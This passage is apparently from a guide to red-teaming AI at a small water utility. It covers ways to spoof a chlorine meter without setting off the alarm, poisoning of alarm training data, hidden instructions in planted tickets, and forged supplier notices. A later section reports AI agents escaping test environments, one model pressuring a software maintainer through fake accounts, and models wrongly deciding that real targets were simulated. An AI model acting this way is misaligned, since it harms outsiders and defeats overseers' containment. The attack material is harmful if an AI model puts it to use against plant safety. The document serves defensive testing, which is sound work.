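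2. The alarm stays silent: *s*(*x* + *d*) < *τ*.
3. When the controller acts on *x* + *d*, the plant enters an unsafe state.

Suppose the water at Larkmere uses up 1.0 mg/L of chlorine, so a dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves a residual of 1.0 mg/L. If the attacker makes the chlorine meter read too high by *d*, the controller cuts the dose until the meter shows 1.0 again, and the true residual falls to 1.0 − *d*. The water is unsafe once *d* exceeds 0.5 mg/L.

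The meter now shows a perfect 1.0, so the alarm can only detect an unusually low dose. If the dose for such water normally has a standard deviation of 0.3 mg/L, and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations, it does not sound until *d* reaches 0.9. Any *d* above 0.5 and below 0.9 therefore solves the tester's problem.

Larkmere could close this gap by lowering the threshold to about 1.67 standard deviations. But if normal variation follows a bell curve, the alarm would sound for about one ordinary reading in ten, instead of one in 370, and staff would soon ignore it. A separate chlorine meter that the attacker can't reach would be a better fix.

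Real detectors monitor many sensors at once, which makes the search harder, but researchers have succeeded at it for years. Much of their work uses data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research. In 2020 Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks from a learned detector by altering, on average, 2.87 of 12 SWaT sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026). An attacker may not need access to the sensor that matters most. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an attack that works through related sensors, under a strict limit on how much it may change.

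Physics helps defenders somewhat, because water that enters a tank must either stay there or leave, but a plant can check this only where it has meters. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), rules of this kind covered 20 of the 35 labelled attacks in data from the SWaT testbed. On WADI, a similar testbed for water distribution, they covered only 3 of 14, because nobody metered consumers' water use.

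Testers should judge an attack by its effect on the physical system. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compared two ways of distorting the voltage readings sent to a learned grid controller. The cruder attack hurt the controller's performance score more. The subtler one changed the readings less than half as much but caused far more voltage violations, which are what a grid operator cares about.

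Red teams should also try to make the AI err in both directions. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied a maintenance agent using NASA data on jet engines. Checking only that the estimated remaining life is within a plausible range misses a failing engine that an attacker has made to look healthy, because many healthy engines have the same estimate.

The three researchers instead compared each estimate with the engine's own history, since a machine's remaining life shouldn't rise from one day to the next. A hidden attacker had been able to pass off a failing engine as healthy in 15.1% of cases, and this check reduced that to zero. The attacker's success rate at making healthy engines look worn out fell from 52.9% to 4.6%. But the check also sent 2.7% of untampered cases to a human.

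### Poisoned training data

A machine-learning alarm learns what is normal only from its training data. If that data includes records of an attack labelled as normal, the alarm learns to treat that attack as normal. An attacker might insert the records, or someone might export a month of archived readings without noticing that they include an incident.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much attack records in the training data harm 11 detectors trained on SWaT data. They added attack records amounting to 1% to 10% of the normal training data, retrained each detector and tested it on clean data. Their main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector catches more attacks with fewer false alarms.

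Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records cut the scores of four of the five best detectors by about half or more. The top performer, a neural network that processes sequences of measurements, fell from 0.88 to 0.44, and another fell from 0.87 to about 0.31. An operator who chose a detector by its score on clean data would probably have picked a fragile one.

Four simpler detectors never lost more than 0.07, but even with clean training data they missed 29% to 42% of attack records, compared with 14% to 23% for the top five. So the operator has to choose between a detector that misses more attacks every day and one that could fail badly if somebody corrupts its data. The second makes more sense the better the operator controls the archive.

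Ozbek and colleagues had labelled attack records from the same plant, which gave the attacker an advantage in their experiment. They also set each alarm's threshold using uncorrupted data, which helped the defender.

For this test at Larkmere, the red team adds marked records to a copy of the archive, retrains a copy of the alarm and counts the attacks that the old version caught but the new one misses. A conventional penetration test then checks whether an outsider could get such records into the real archive. Larkmere needs both results to judge whether poisoning is a serious risk.

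### The May 2026 guidance on agents

Agents have weaknesses that a controller doesn't, because they read text from many people and can act through other software. On 1 May 2026 cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on them, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in it, none with the force of law. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

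- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own account did it.
- **Design and configuration:** the operator sets the system up badly, for instance by checking permissions once at start-up and never again.
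- **Behaviour:** the agent does something its owner didn't intend. An agent whose job is to maximise uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structure:** a failure spreads through connected agents and tools, as when one agent invents an answer and the next accepts it as fact.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent, tool or design choice caused an error.

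These categories help reveal large gaps in a scope, but they don't separate attacks from accidents. The behaviour category includes both prompt injection and the agent that turns off updates with no attacker involved.

The advice on adversarial testing is more detailed than the single line in the December 2025 guidance. Developers and vendors should test agents in an isolated environment before release, look for loopholes and unexpected abilities, and run simulations in which several agents attack or components fail. They should vary the agent's tools and degree of autonomy, and repeat the same task many times to see the full range of its behaviour. Vendors and operators should regularly run penetration tests and red-team exercises "specifically targeting agentic behaviours" and check whether an agent can get around its guardrails, monitors and human approvers, though the agencies don't say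 how often.

They warn that an agent may behave differently during such tests and that a small change in wording can change the result. They write that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Larkmere can reduce these problems by making its test tickets look like real ones and wording them in many ways, but a clean result would still be weaker evidence than one on ordinary software.

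The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security version, STPA-Sec, for finding weaknesses that arise between components. Safety engineers use STPA to work back from losses to the control actions that could cause them, and then to the reasons somebody or something might take those actions. Larkmere's four steps are a simplified version of STPA. The full analysis would suit a nuclear plant, but staff at a small waterworks can probably do the simplified one in a day.

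The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Larkmere's agent proposes settings that affect the chlorine in drinking water. Those settings are hard to call low-risk, even if a human approves them. The managers could reasonably limit the agent to summarising tickets. If they want it to keep proposing settings, they need to know how much protection human approval gives.

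### Hidden instructions, permissions and suppliers

*TwinGridShield* (2026) points out that untrusted text can reach an agent in a control room through an equipment description, a vendor document, a ticket or a note on an alarm. To test for prompt injection, Larkmere's red team would file pairs of tickets, identical except for a hidden instruction in one, and compare the agent's proposals. It would repeat this many times, since the agent may obey the instruction only occasionally.

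The comparison has to cover everything the agent writes. The monitor that Arunkumar and colleagues built stopped injected text from changing a repair's urgency, but not from changing other parts of the work order. If Larkmere's testers looked only at the proposed chlorine target, they could miss a change to the meter correction that had the same effect on the water.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-message attacks on five language-model agents running a simulated nuclear control room. The attacker sent up to ten messages per session, posing as an outsider, a colleague, a supplier or a helper agent. An attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so nobody had to judge whether a reply sounded dangerous.

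When the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded against each model. The attacks that succeeded differed from model to model. Fifty worked against at least one model, but none worked against all four. A supplier's test of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and the scope of a test should name the exact model and version.

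The effect of defences also depends on the model. In one set-up, adding ten guardrails cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 18.1% to 1.4%, but against Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. With 72 sessions in each group, that rise could easily be chance, but the guardrails clearly didn't protect the second model as they did the first.

Replaying recorded attacks may also understate the danger. When Lee and colleagues generated new attacks for each model in a larger experiment, 23.7% succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 11.4% and 8.7% in the replay. The two sets of attacks weren't matched, so the gap is only suggestive. The plant was also a simple text simulation, and both developers have since released newer models, so these rates are not forecasts for a real control room.

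Excessive permissions are easier to test because the tester doesn't have to fool the model. The red team logs in with the agent's own account on a copy of the system and tries everything the agent shouldn't be able to do, such as changing a setting without approval or deleting a log. If any of these actions succeeds, Larkmere should assume an attacker will eventually find the words that make the agent do it, and remove the permission.

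A compromised supplier is harder to imitate, since Larkmere can't authorise anyone to break into another company. The red team can instead simulate the result of a break-in by sending a forged notice from the chlorine meter's maker, or putting an altered model file where the next update should be, and see whether anyone checks the source before using it. CISA and its partners advise operators to sign contracts that require suppliers to tell them when they discover that an AI product can give improper advice, and that leave operators in control of turning its AI features off.

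### When the approver sees the same false picture

Larkmere's last defence against a bad proposal is the shift operator. Suppose an attacker uses a planted ticket to convince the agent that the chlorine meter reads 0.6 mg/L too low, and the agent proposes adding 0.6 to every reading. If the operator approves, the controller cuts the dose until the corrected reading returns to 1.0 mg/L. The true residual is then 0.4 mg/L, but the screen shows the 1.0 the operator expects.

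*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this kind of error in a simulated power network with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of the installations export more power, and an automatic checker approved it if the predicted voltage stayed within limits. The checker relied partly on readings from the installations. It would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests with genuine readings, but it approved 95% of them when an attacker falsified the readings.

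Asking the same installations for their readings again barely helped, and the checker still approved 94% of unsafe requests. A check that read as many as four customer electricity meters outside the attacker's control approved 3.1%. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, though every safe request in the experiment was within 1% of the voltage limit, where a cautious checker will often reject requests.

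The 3.1% figure comes from attacks designed to beat the original checker. Xia then designed attacks against the new check, and one of them got 87% of unsafe requests through because the check still used the installations' reported output to predict how far the voltage would rise. After Xia fixed that flaw, tailored attacks got 20% through. Larkmere should tell its red team how the defences work and give it time to adapt. Otherwise, the utility's tests may understate how many unsafe requests a tailored attack could get through.

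Xia also had three Claude models decide on the requests, with the independent meters available as a tool. When the solar readings were false, the models usually consulted the meters, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company managing the installations, saying that verification wasn't required. Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. Applying the independent check automatically to the models' decisions blocked all three unsafe approvals.

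Ordinary mistakes caused at least as much trouble as the note. When the network's records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of three power lines), the models caused violations on five of 69 unsafe requests. The independent check was also weaker here, because the meters' records can contain the same error.

Larkmere can test whether a human approver does better or worse than these models by putting several shifts of operators on a training simulator and mixing a few wrong proposals in with ordinary ones. The testers should record what each operator looked at as well as the decision, to distinguish operators who rejected a bad correction on a lucky hunch from those who first asked for a hand test, a method that will work again. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. But if the approval screen shows only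 the agent's explanation and the corrected reading, the screen and the procedure are at fault, and more training on how AI works won't fix them.

### Larkmere's test scope

| Item | What Larkmere and the red team agree |
|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Water with a residual below 0.5 mg/L leaves the plant for more than two hours. |
| Systems and people tested | The dosing controller, its alarm and the maintenance agent, in the exact versions now in use; the ticket desk; the approval screen; the shift operators and their procedures. |
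| Left out | Overdosing, because an engineer will confirm the pump's limit; billing and email; suppliers' own systems; criminals' use of AI to break into the office network; gradual loss of accuracy, which Larkmere monitors separately. |
| Assumed attacker | Knows how the alarm works, can file tickets as a contractor and can imitate a supplier. Cannot alter the hand tests. Any further access is stated in the scenario. |
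| False meter reading | The attacker can shift the chlorine meter's signal by up to 0.8 mg/L. Can this cause the harm without setting off the alarm? |
| Poisoned archive | The attacker adds attack records equal to 1% of the alarm's training data. Which attacks does the retrained alarm miss that the current one catches? |
| Planted ticket | A contractor's ticket contains a hidden instruction. Does the agent propose a harmful setting, and does the shift operator approve it? |
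| Forged supplier notice | A notice that appears to come from the meter's maker recommends a false correction. Does anyone confirm it with the maker? |
| Agent's permissions | The attacker has the agent's account. Can it change a setting without approval, or delete a log? |
| Where the test runs | On copies connected to a simulated plant, and on the operators' training simulator. Nothing touches the live water supply. |
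| What counts as success | For the meter, ticket and notice, the simulated residual meets the definition of harm. For the archive, the retrained alarm misses an attack that the current one catches. For permissions, the forbidden action works. Testers record every attempt, including failures. |
| Who is in charge | The operations manager and the head of water quality, either of whom can stop the test. |
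| Decisions that depend on the result | Whether to buy a separate chlorine meter, require a hand test before any meter correction, tighten control of the archive, or stop the agent from proposing dosing settings. |

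## Testing without causing an outage

Larkmere's scope keeps every test away from the live water supply. Companies routinely let red teams attack their live office networks, but plant equipment can fail under probing that wouldn't disrupt an office computer. Some attacks on AI also can't be demonstrated on a live plant without causing the damage a real attack would.

### Why plants break more easily than offices

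A tester on an office network often begins with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address to see which machines respond. This doesn't disrupt a laptop, but many industrial controllers are designed to handle only a few kinds of message from a few known machines, and an unfamiliar message can freeze them.

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (2005), by David Duggan of Sandia National Laboratories, includes examples of tests that disrupted equipment. During one ping sweep, a robotic arm about three metres long, which had been on standby, swung through 180 degrees. Another sweep, meant only to make an inventory, froze a control system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. Testers who were supposed to examine a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the control system and locked up the controls. The utility couldn't send gas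 through its pipelines for four hours. Newer equipment is generally sturdier, but plants keep controllers for decades, so some from that period are probably still running.

Red teams' own tools can also malfunction. CISA (2024) reported that during its 2023 test of a large federal agency, a bug in one of the red team's remote-access tools produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in an afternoon. The agency's monitoring did not flag it. On a slow control network, where machines need readings to arrive on time, the same bug could interrupt the industrial process.

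Recovery is harder too. Restarting a frozen office server can mean losing an hour of email, but a waterworks may have to stop treatment to restart a controller while the town goes on using water.

Testing AI on a live plant can cause harm even when the equipment isn't fragile. A tester on an office network can prove a break-in by copying a harmless file. But to prove on the live plant that a false reading makes Larkmere's controller underdose the water, the tester would have to cause an actual underdose. If the false readings end up in the archive, the red team will also have accidentally poisoned the alarm's training data.

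### Four places to run a test

| Setting | Realism | Risk to the plant | Cost | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copy of the model | Real model, but no plant and no staff | Almost none, if the copy holds no working passwords | Lowest, even for thousands of attempts | Whether a bad output would affect the plant, or whether anyone would catch it |
| Simulated plant | As good as the simulation | Almost none, if nothing connects it to the real plant | Moderate to high, because someone has to build and maintain it | Anything its builders left out |
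| AI running beside the live plant without control | Real inputs, no consequences | Low, but it needs a link to live data | Moderate: a second copy and weeks of staff time | How the plant and the AI would react to each other |
| Live system | Highest | Real, however careful the testers are | Highest per attempt, with staff on standby | What would have happened after the testers stopped |

CISA and its partners recommend moving through stages like these as a system matures. Testers should also go back to an earlier stage when a live test turns up something they need to repeat many times.

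An offline copy is suitable for testing the model alone, such as measuring how often Larkmere's maintenance agent follows an instruction hidden in a ticket. If the agent's language model runs on the supplier's computers, the copy needs one outside connection and is not fully offline. Larkmere should remove passwords and live network addresses from the copied tickets and manuals, because the copy could otherwise contain everything needed to reach the real plant.

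A simulated plant shows the physical effects of an attack, but only those its builders thought to model. Suppose they assumed that the dosing pump always delivers the dose the controller requests. A worn pump might deliver 10% less, so the controller would request more to compensate. If the alarm monitors the requested dose, that increase offsets part of an attacker's reduction. The attacker could then lower the chlorine residual to zero without triggering the alarm, which no test on the simulator would reveal. With a new pump, the lowest residual the attacker could reach undetected would be about 0.1 mg/L.

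Good simulators are expensive, and small utilities rarely have one. In February 2026, Pablo José Hernández, Puerto Rico's non-voting member of the House, introduced a bill that would authorise $100 million in grants for testbeds that simulate grid-scale cyberattacks. A grid testbed would not help Larkmere much. congress.wiki (2026), an unofficial site that summarises bills, lists colleges, universities and national laboratories as eligible for the grants, but not operators. It records no progress since Hernández introduced the bill.

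In the third setting, often called shadow mode, the AI receives real readings and tickets while the existing system keeps control. This works well for counting false alarms, but it can produce misleading results about an attack.

Suppose the testers make the shadow controller's chlorine reading 0.8 mg/L too high. If the controller were setting the real dose, it would cut the dose by 0.8 and stop, because the meter would then show the target of 1.0. The alarm doesn't sound until the dose is 0.9 below normal, so it would stay silent while the true residual fell to 0.2. But in shadow mode the cuts never reach the water, so the false reading stays at 1.8, the controller keeps cutting its proposed dose, and the shadow alarm soon goes off. Larkmere would wrongly conclude that its alarm would catch this attack on the live system.

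Live tests show what the other settings can't, mainly how people behave on an ordinary shift when they don't know they're being tested. But testers have to stop before the harm occurs, so they always have to infer the last step. They also get few attempts, on whatever day they choose. Larkmere could answer nearly all its questions in the first two settings and use a live test only to find out whether a forged supplier notice would get past the real ticket desk and night shift.

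### Rules of engagement for a live test

Suppose Larkmere's managers amend the scope to allow that one test. They and the red team first write the rules of engagement for what the testers may touch, at what times, and when they must stop.

The control team is the operations manager, the head of water quality and one network administrator. Nobody else at Larkmere knows about the test. One of the three stays near the control room throughout, and any of them can end the test without the red team's agreement.

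The permitted targets are the ticket desk, the maintenance agent and the approval screen, each listed by name and address. Everything else is off limits, including systems that the red team could easily reach from those targets. Networks are often set up to trust one another. In the 2023 federal test, CISA's red team found a way from the tested agency's network into an outside partner's. A tester who did that from Larkmere might enter the meter maker's network without the company's permission.

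Before the test, an engineer locks the chlorine meter's calibration. The shift operator can still approve the false correction on the usual screen, but the approval changes nothing. The engineer checks the lock by approving a tiny correction and confirming that the reading doesn't move.

Staff also need to be able to run the dosing by hand, with the pump at a fixed speed and frequent water samples. Larkmere should practise this in an ordinary drill some weeks before the live test, so that staff don't guess the test is coming. If the drill goes badly, the live test has to wait, because being unable to dose by hand is a more urgent problem than the one the managers wanted to study.

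Stop conditions should be observable without interpretation. The control team draws its own water samples and ends the test if the residual falls below 0.8 mg/L, well above the 0.5 mg/L at which harm begins. The team also ends the test if the pump changes speed for no known reason, if a storm or burst main needs the staff's attention, if it can't reach the red team, or if anyone finds signs of a real intruder.

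A good defence could also cause an outage if it cuts off a network that the plant depends on. In August 2026 CISA published the results of a red-team test at a water facility, which quickly isolated the intruders and stopped their attempts to go further (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Defenders should react like that, but Larkmere's control team should step in after staff decide to disconnect something important and before they do it.

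Emergency contacts should be listed on paper with telephone numbers, so that they can be reached even if the network is down. The list covers the red team's leader, the AI supplier, the company that hosts the agent and the state drinking-water regulator. The red team logs the time and network address of everything it does, so that the control team can tell the test from a real attack.

The people on the list need the authority to act on the reports they receive. In the 2023 test, the red team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server it had used to get in. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. By then somebody had published working attack code, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw. Testers should report such a flaw immediately, even if fixing it disrupts the rest of their plan.

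Clean-up starts with removing the testers' tools and accounts and restoring any settings they changed. Larkmere must also withdraw the forged notice, delete test records from the archive that trains the alarm, and clear anything the agent has stored in its memory. Security logs should stay. CISA's team left them intact so that the agency's defenders could reconstruct what happened.

### Who has to give permission

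In 2019 sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire who had broken into the county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to do it. The county, which owned the building, said the state had no right to authorise a break-in. The testers spent a night in jail because their contract was with the state and not the county, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

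The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. It also prohibits causing damage without authorization. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and victims can sue. A red team therefore needs permission from the owner of every system it tests, and a single AI product may run on equipment belonging to several companies.

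In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. The ruling helps a tester who uses a valid account to type hostile prompts, but not one who gets into another customer's data.

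Outside testers at Larkmere need permission from at least three parties:

- **The operator.** The letter should come from someone who can bind the town, name the systems and dates, and say who pays if something breaks. CISA can test federal agencies without notice or consent, but its authority doesn't extend to a town's waterworks.
- **The AI supplier.** Suppliers' terms often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A breach may be only a contract dispute, but the supplier can suspend the account, and the utility would then lose its agent in the middle of the test. A separate test account and written approval avoid this.
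- **The cloud host.** The large hosts generally let customers test what they rent, often without asking first. They forbid tests that could affect other customers, such as flooding a server with traffic.

Larkmere can't give permission on behalf of the other two. If the supplier refuses, the utility can still test its own procedures, permissions and approval screen, but it will learn less about the model. The utility should ask for testing rights before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

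*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies' terms deter good-faith testing by independent researchers, who fear suspension or a lawsuit. It asked the companies to promise not to punish such work. Even with that promise, researchers would need the utility's permission to test a live waterworks.

It is also unclear who must do what when a test goes wrong. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that work is done, Larkmere's contracts have to specify each party's responsibilities.

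### When AI agents left their test environments

The rules so far depend on a human tester reading them and knowing where to stop. Red teams now also use AI agents, which can try attacks far faster than people can but don't reliably stick to the agreed targets.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies have said their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites in the summer of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. This is a guess, but the lack of a reliable count suggests that the companies did little monitoring.

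The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the same problem. In July 2026 it discovered that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people who had no connection to the tests. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) said that no real-world harm resulted. It concluded that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

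*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had done this. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the paper reports similar results in models from other companies.

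Larkmere's simulator is meant to look like the real plant, so an agent that has spent a week attacking the simulator might treat the real controller as part of the exercise. An instruction to leave the live plant alone is worth including, but these results suggest that it can't replace keeping the agent disconnected from the plant.

In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the agent was working on a health research task at the time. If so, this case may not belong with the others, because the agent may have strayed during ordinary work rather than escaped from a security test.

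Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September, about three months after it happened, and criticised OpenAI's response. He said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). For an operator, the delay is at least as worrying as the access to files. If an agent entered a waterworks' systems by mistake, the waterworks would want to know the same day, because it would have to check every setting the agent could have changed.

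Agents have since become better at this kind of work. AISI builds mock networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well models can hack. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have now beaten the hardest range AISI has built. The skills needed to beat a range overlap with those needed to escape from one, so a test environment that was secure enough for last year's agents may not be secure enough for these.

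### The October 2026 guidance

The federal response came in October 2026, when NIST (represented by CAISSI), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

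The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, such as manipulating physical equipment without authorisation. They exclude actions that result mainly from an attacker's instructions, so if Larkmere's maintenance agent obeys a planted ticket, that counts as an attack on an AI system. It would be a control incident if the red team's own agent moved from the simulator to the real pump without being instructed to. A near-miss, such as an agent finding an open route to the pump but not taking it, also deserves investigation.

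The agencies' first group of practices concerns isolation. They want testers to give an agent only the access its task requires and to discard each machine after one test. Where possible, the agent should be able to reach only addresses on an approved list, through a monitored gateway. Testers should also look for places where agents could leave notes for one another or copy themselves, and should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up "frequently".

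No single barrier is enough if agents find mistakes that often. CyberScoop describes three layers around the model: the harness (the software that gives the model tools), the computer that runs the harness, and the wider network. Each can block or detect what another misses. For example, if a faulty harness lets an agent send a command to Larkmere's pump, the network should still have no route to the pump.

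The monitoring tools should sit outside the agent's environment, and testers shouldn't rely on AI alone to run them. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured a mixture of human oversight, technical controls and AI. A small utility's test produces far less data, so a person can watch every connection that leaves the test machines.

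Shutdown policies specify in advance which events end a test. The agencies recommend automatic enforcement and a quick way to terminate an agent, because a person may need minutes to understand what an agent did in seconds. Before restarting, testers should verify and strengthen containment. Once senior executives know the risks, they should take part in decisions to pause or resume testing. The last three practices cover warning affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

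NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems to red-team "only" where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems". Clear instructions and a record of good behavior aren't enough if the agent could still do harm by going out of scope. The agencies also list AI red teaming for critical systems among their areas for future work, so they have not yet explained how to test close to this limit.

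Larkmere can apply the rule fairly easily. The red team may use an AI agent against the offline copy and the simulated plant if both run on rented machines with no connection to the waterworks. The machines can reach only one outside address, the supplier's test account, through a gateway that logs everything. Before the agent starts, a human tester spends a day trying to reach anything else from those machines. If the agent requests any other address, the gateway automatically cuts the connection, and nobody restarts the test until the head of water quality has heard why it happened.

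Shadow mode is harder, since it needs live data. A one-way link that physically can't carry anything back to the plant would satisfy the rule, but an ordinary network connection with a firewall probably wouldn't, because one wrong setting could open a route back. If Larkmere can't afford the one-way link, it can carry recorded data across by hand.

Only people carry out the red team's tests on the live plant, but AI can help them prepare. It might draft 200 versions of the forged supplier notice and try them on the copy. A human tester then reads the most successful one, checks that it asks for nothing dangerous, and sends it to the ticket desk.

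Using human testers in the live test would make the utility's defenders look quicker than they are, because real attackers don't follow federal guidance and some will use AI agents that work much faster than Larkmere's testers. Larkmere can correct for this partly by timing an AI agent's attack in the simulated plant and comparing it with how long the night shift took to notice the human testers' attack. If the agent needs four minutes to finish and the shift needs forty to notice, Larkmere can't depend on its staff to interrupt such an attack, and the separate chlorine meter becomes much easier to justify.

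## Scoring attacks and checking repairs

The difference between four minutes and forty is easy to interpret. Many of the Larkmere red team's other results will be harder to interpret, because a language model can reject a planted ticket in one attempt and obey the same ticket in another. One success proves that an attack can work, but it takes many attempts to find out how often it works or to show that a repair made a difference.

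### What a success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's defined goal. If Larkmere's agent proposes a harmful meter correction after 6 of 300 planted tickets, the rate is 2%. Someone who can file one ticket can usually file more, so the chance of success over repeated attempts also matters. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 2% and 50 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. *AgentCanary* (2026) likewise notes that even moderate success rates add up to a large risk as agents in daily use act more often.

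Now suppose that all 300 tickets fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of clean trials, meaning trials in which no attack succeeds. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Smaller tests leave a much higher limit. *DefenseComposer* (2026), using a slightly more cautious formula, reports an upper bound of 8.8% after 40 runs with no successes. A rate of 1% may still be unsafe, because it gives an attacker an even chance of at least one success in 69 tickets.

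The same arithmetic applies to AI that misbehaves without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people in nine of AISI's 43 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the test five times would have a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

### When attempts are not independent

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Suppose one wording in fifty always fools the agent and the others never do, so the average success rate is 2%. Over 50 attempts, an attacker who picks a wording at random each time has about a 64% chance of fooling the agent at least once, but one who picks a single wording at random and keeps resending it has only a 2% chance.

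Real models usually fall somewhere in between. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated that an attacker making ten varied attempts on an unguarded agent would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time. The estimate fell to 93.6% when the attacker sent the same prompt ten times.

Similar test tickets also make a clean result look stronger than it is. Suppose Larkmere's 300 tickets are 12 basic attacks, each reworded 25 times, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides 300 by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, so the tickets carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur warns this correction is approximate.

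Counting trials is harder when a skilled tester changes each ticket in response to the last reply. Kaur counts a hundred such tickets as one trial because each depends on the one before. A second trial requires another tester to start from scratch. Larkmere should therefore report the fixed tickets and the adaptive attacks separately.

Kaur also recommends a positive control, in which the red team attacks a model already known to be vulnerable. If the testers can't hijack that model, their failure to hijack Larkmere's agent is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

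### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported 89% for one way of breaking a model's safeguards and 31% for another. The researchers had generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising for the first figure, but had judged only a single answer to each request for the second. The two figures can't show which method is better, because generating more answers can itself raise the rate. If each answer had just a 1% chance of breaking the rules, at least one of 392 would do so about 98% of the time.

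The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. The judge can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other if it tends to miss successful attacks on the first and count failed attacks on the second as successes.

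In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs of an agent. They nearly agreed on complete successes, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the first judge found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the second in 7.3%. If a contract required that attacks influence the agent, fully or partially, in less than 10% of runs, the agent would pass with the first judge (7.6%) and fail with the second (12.6%).

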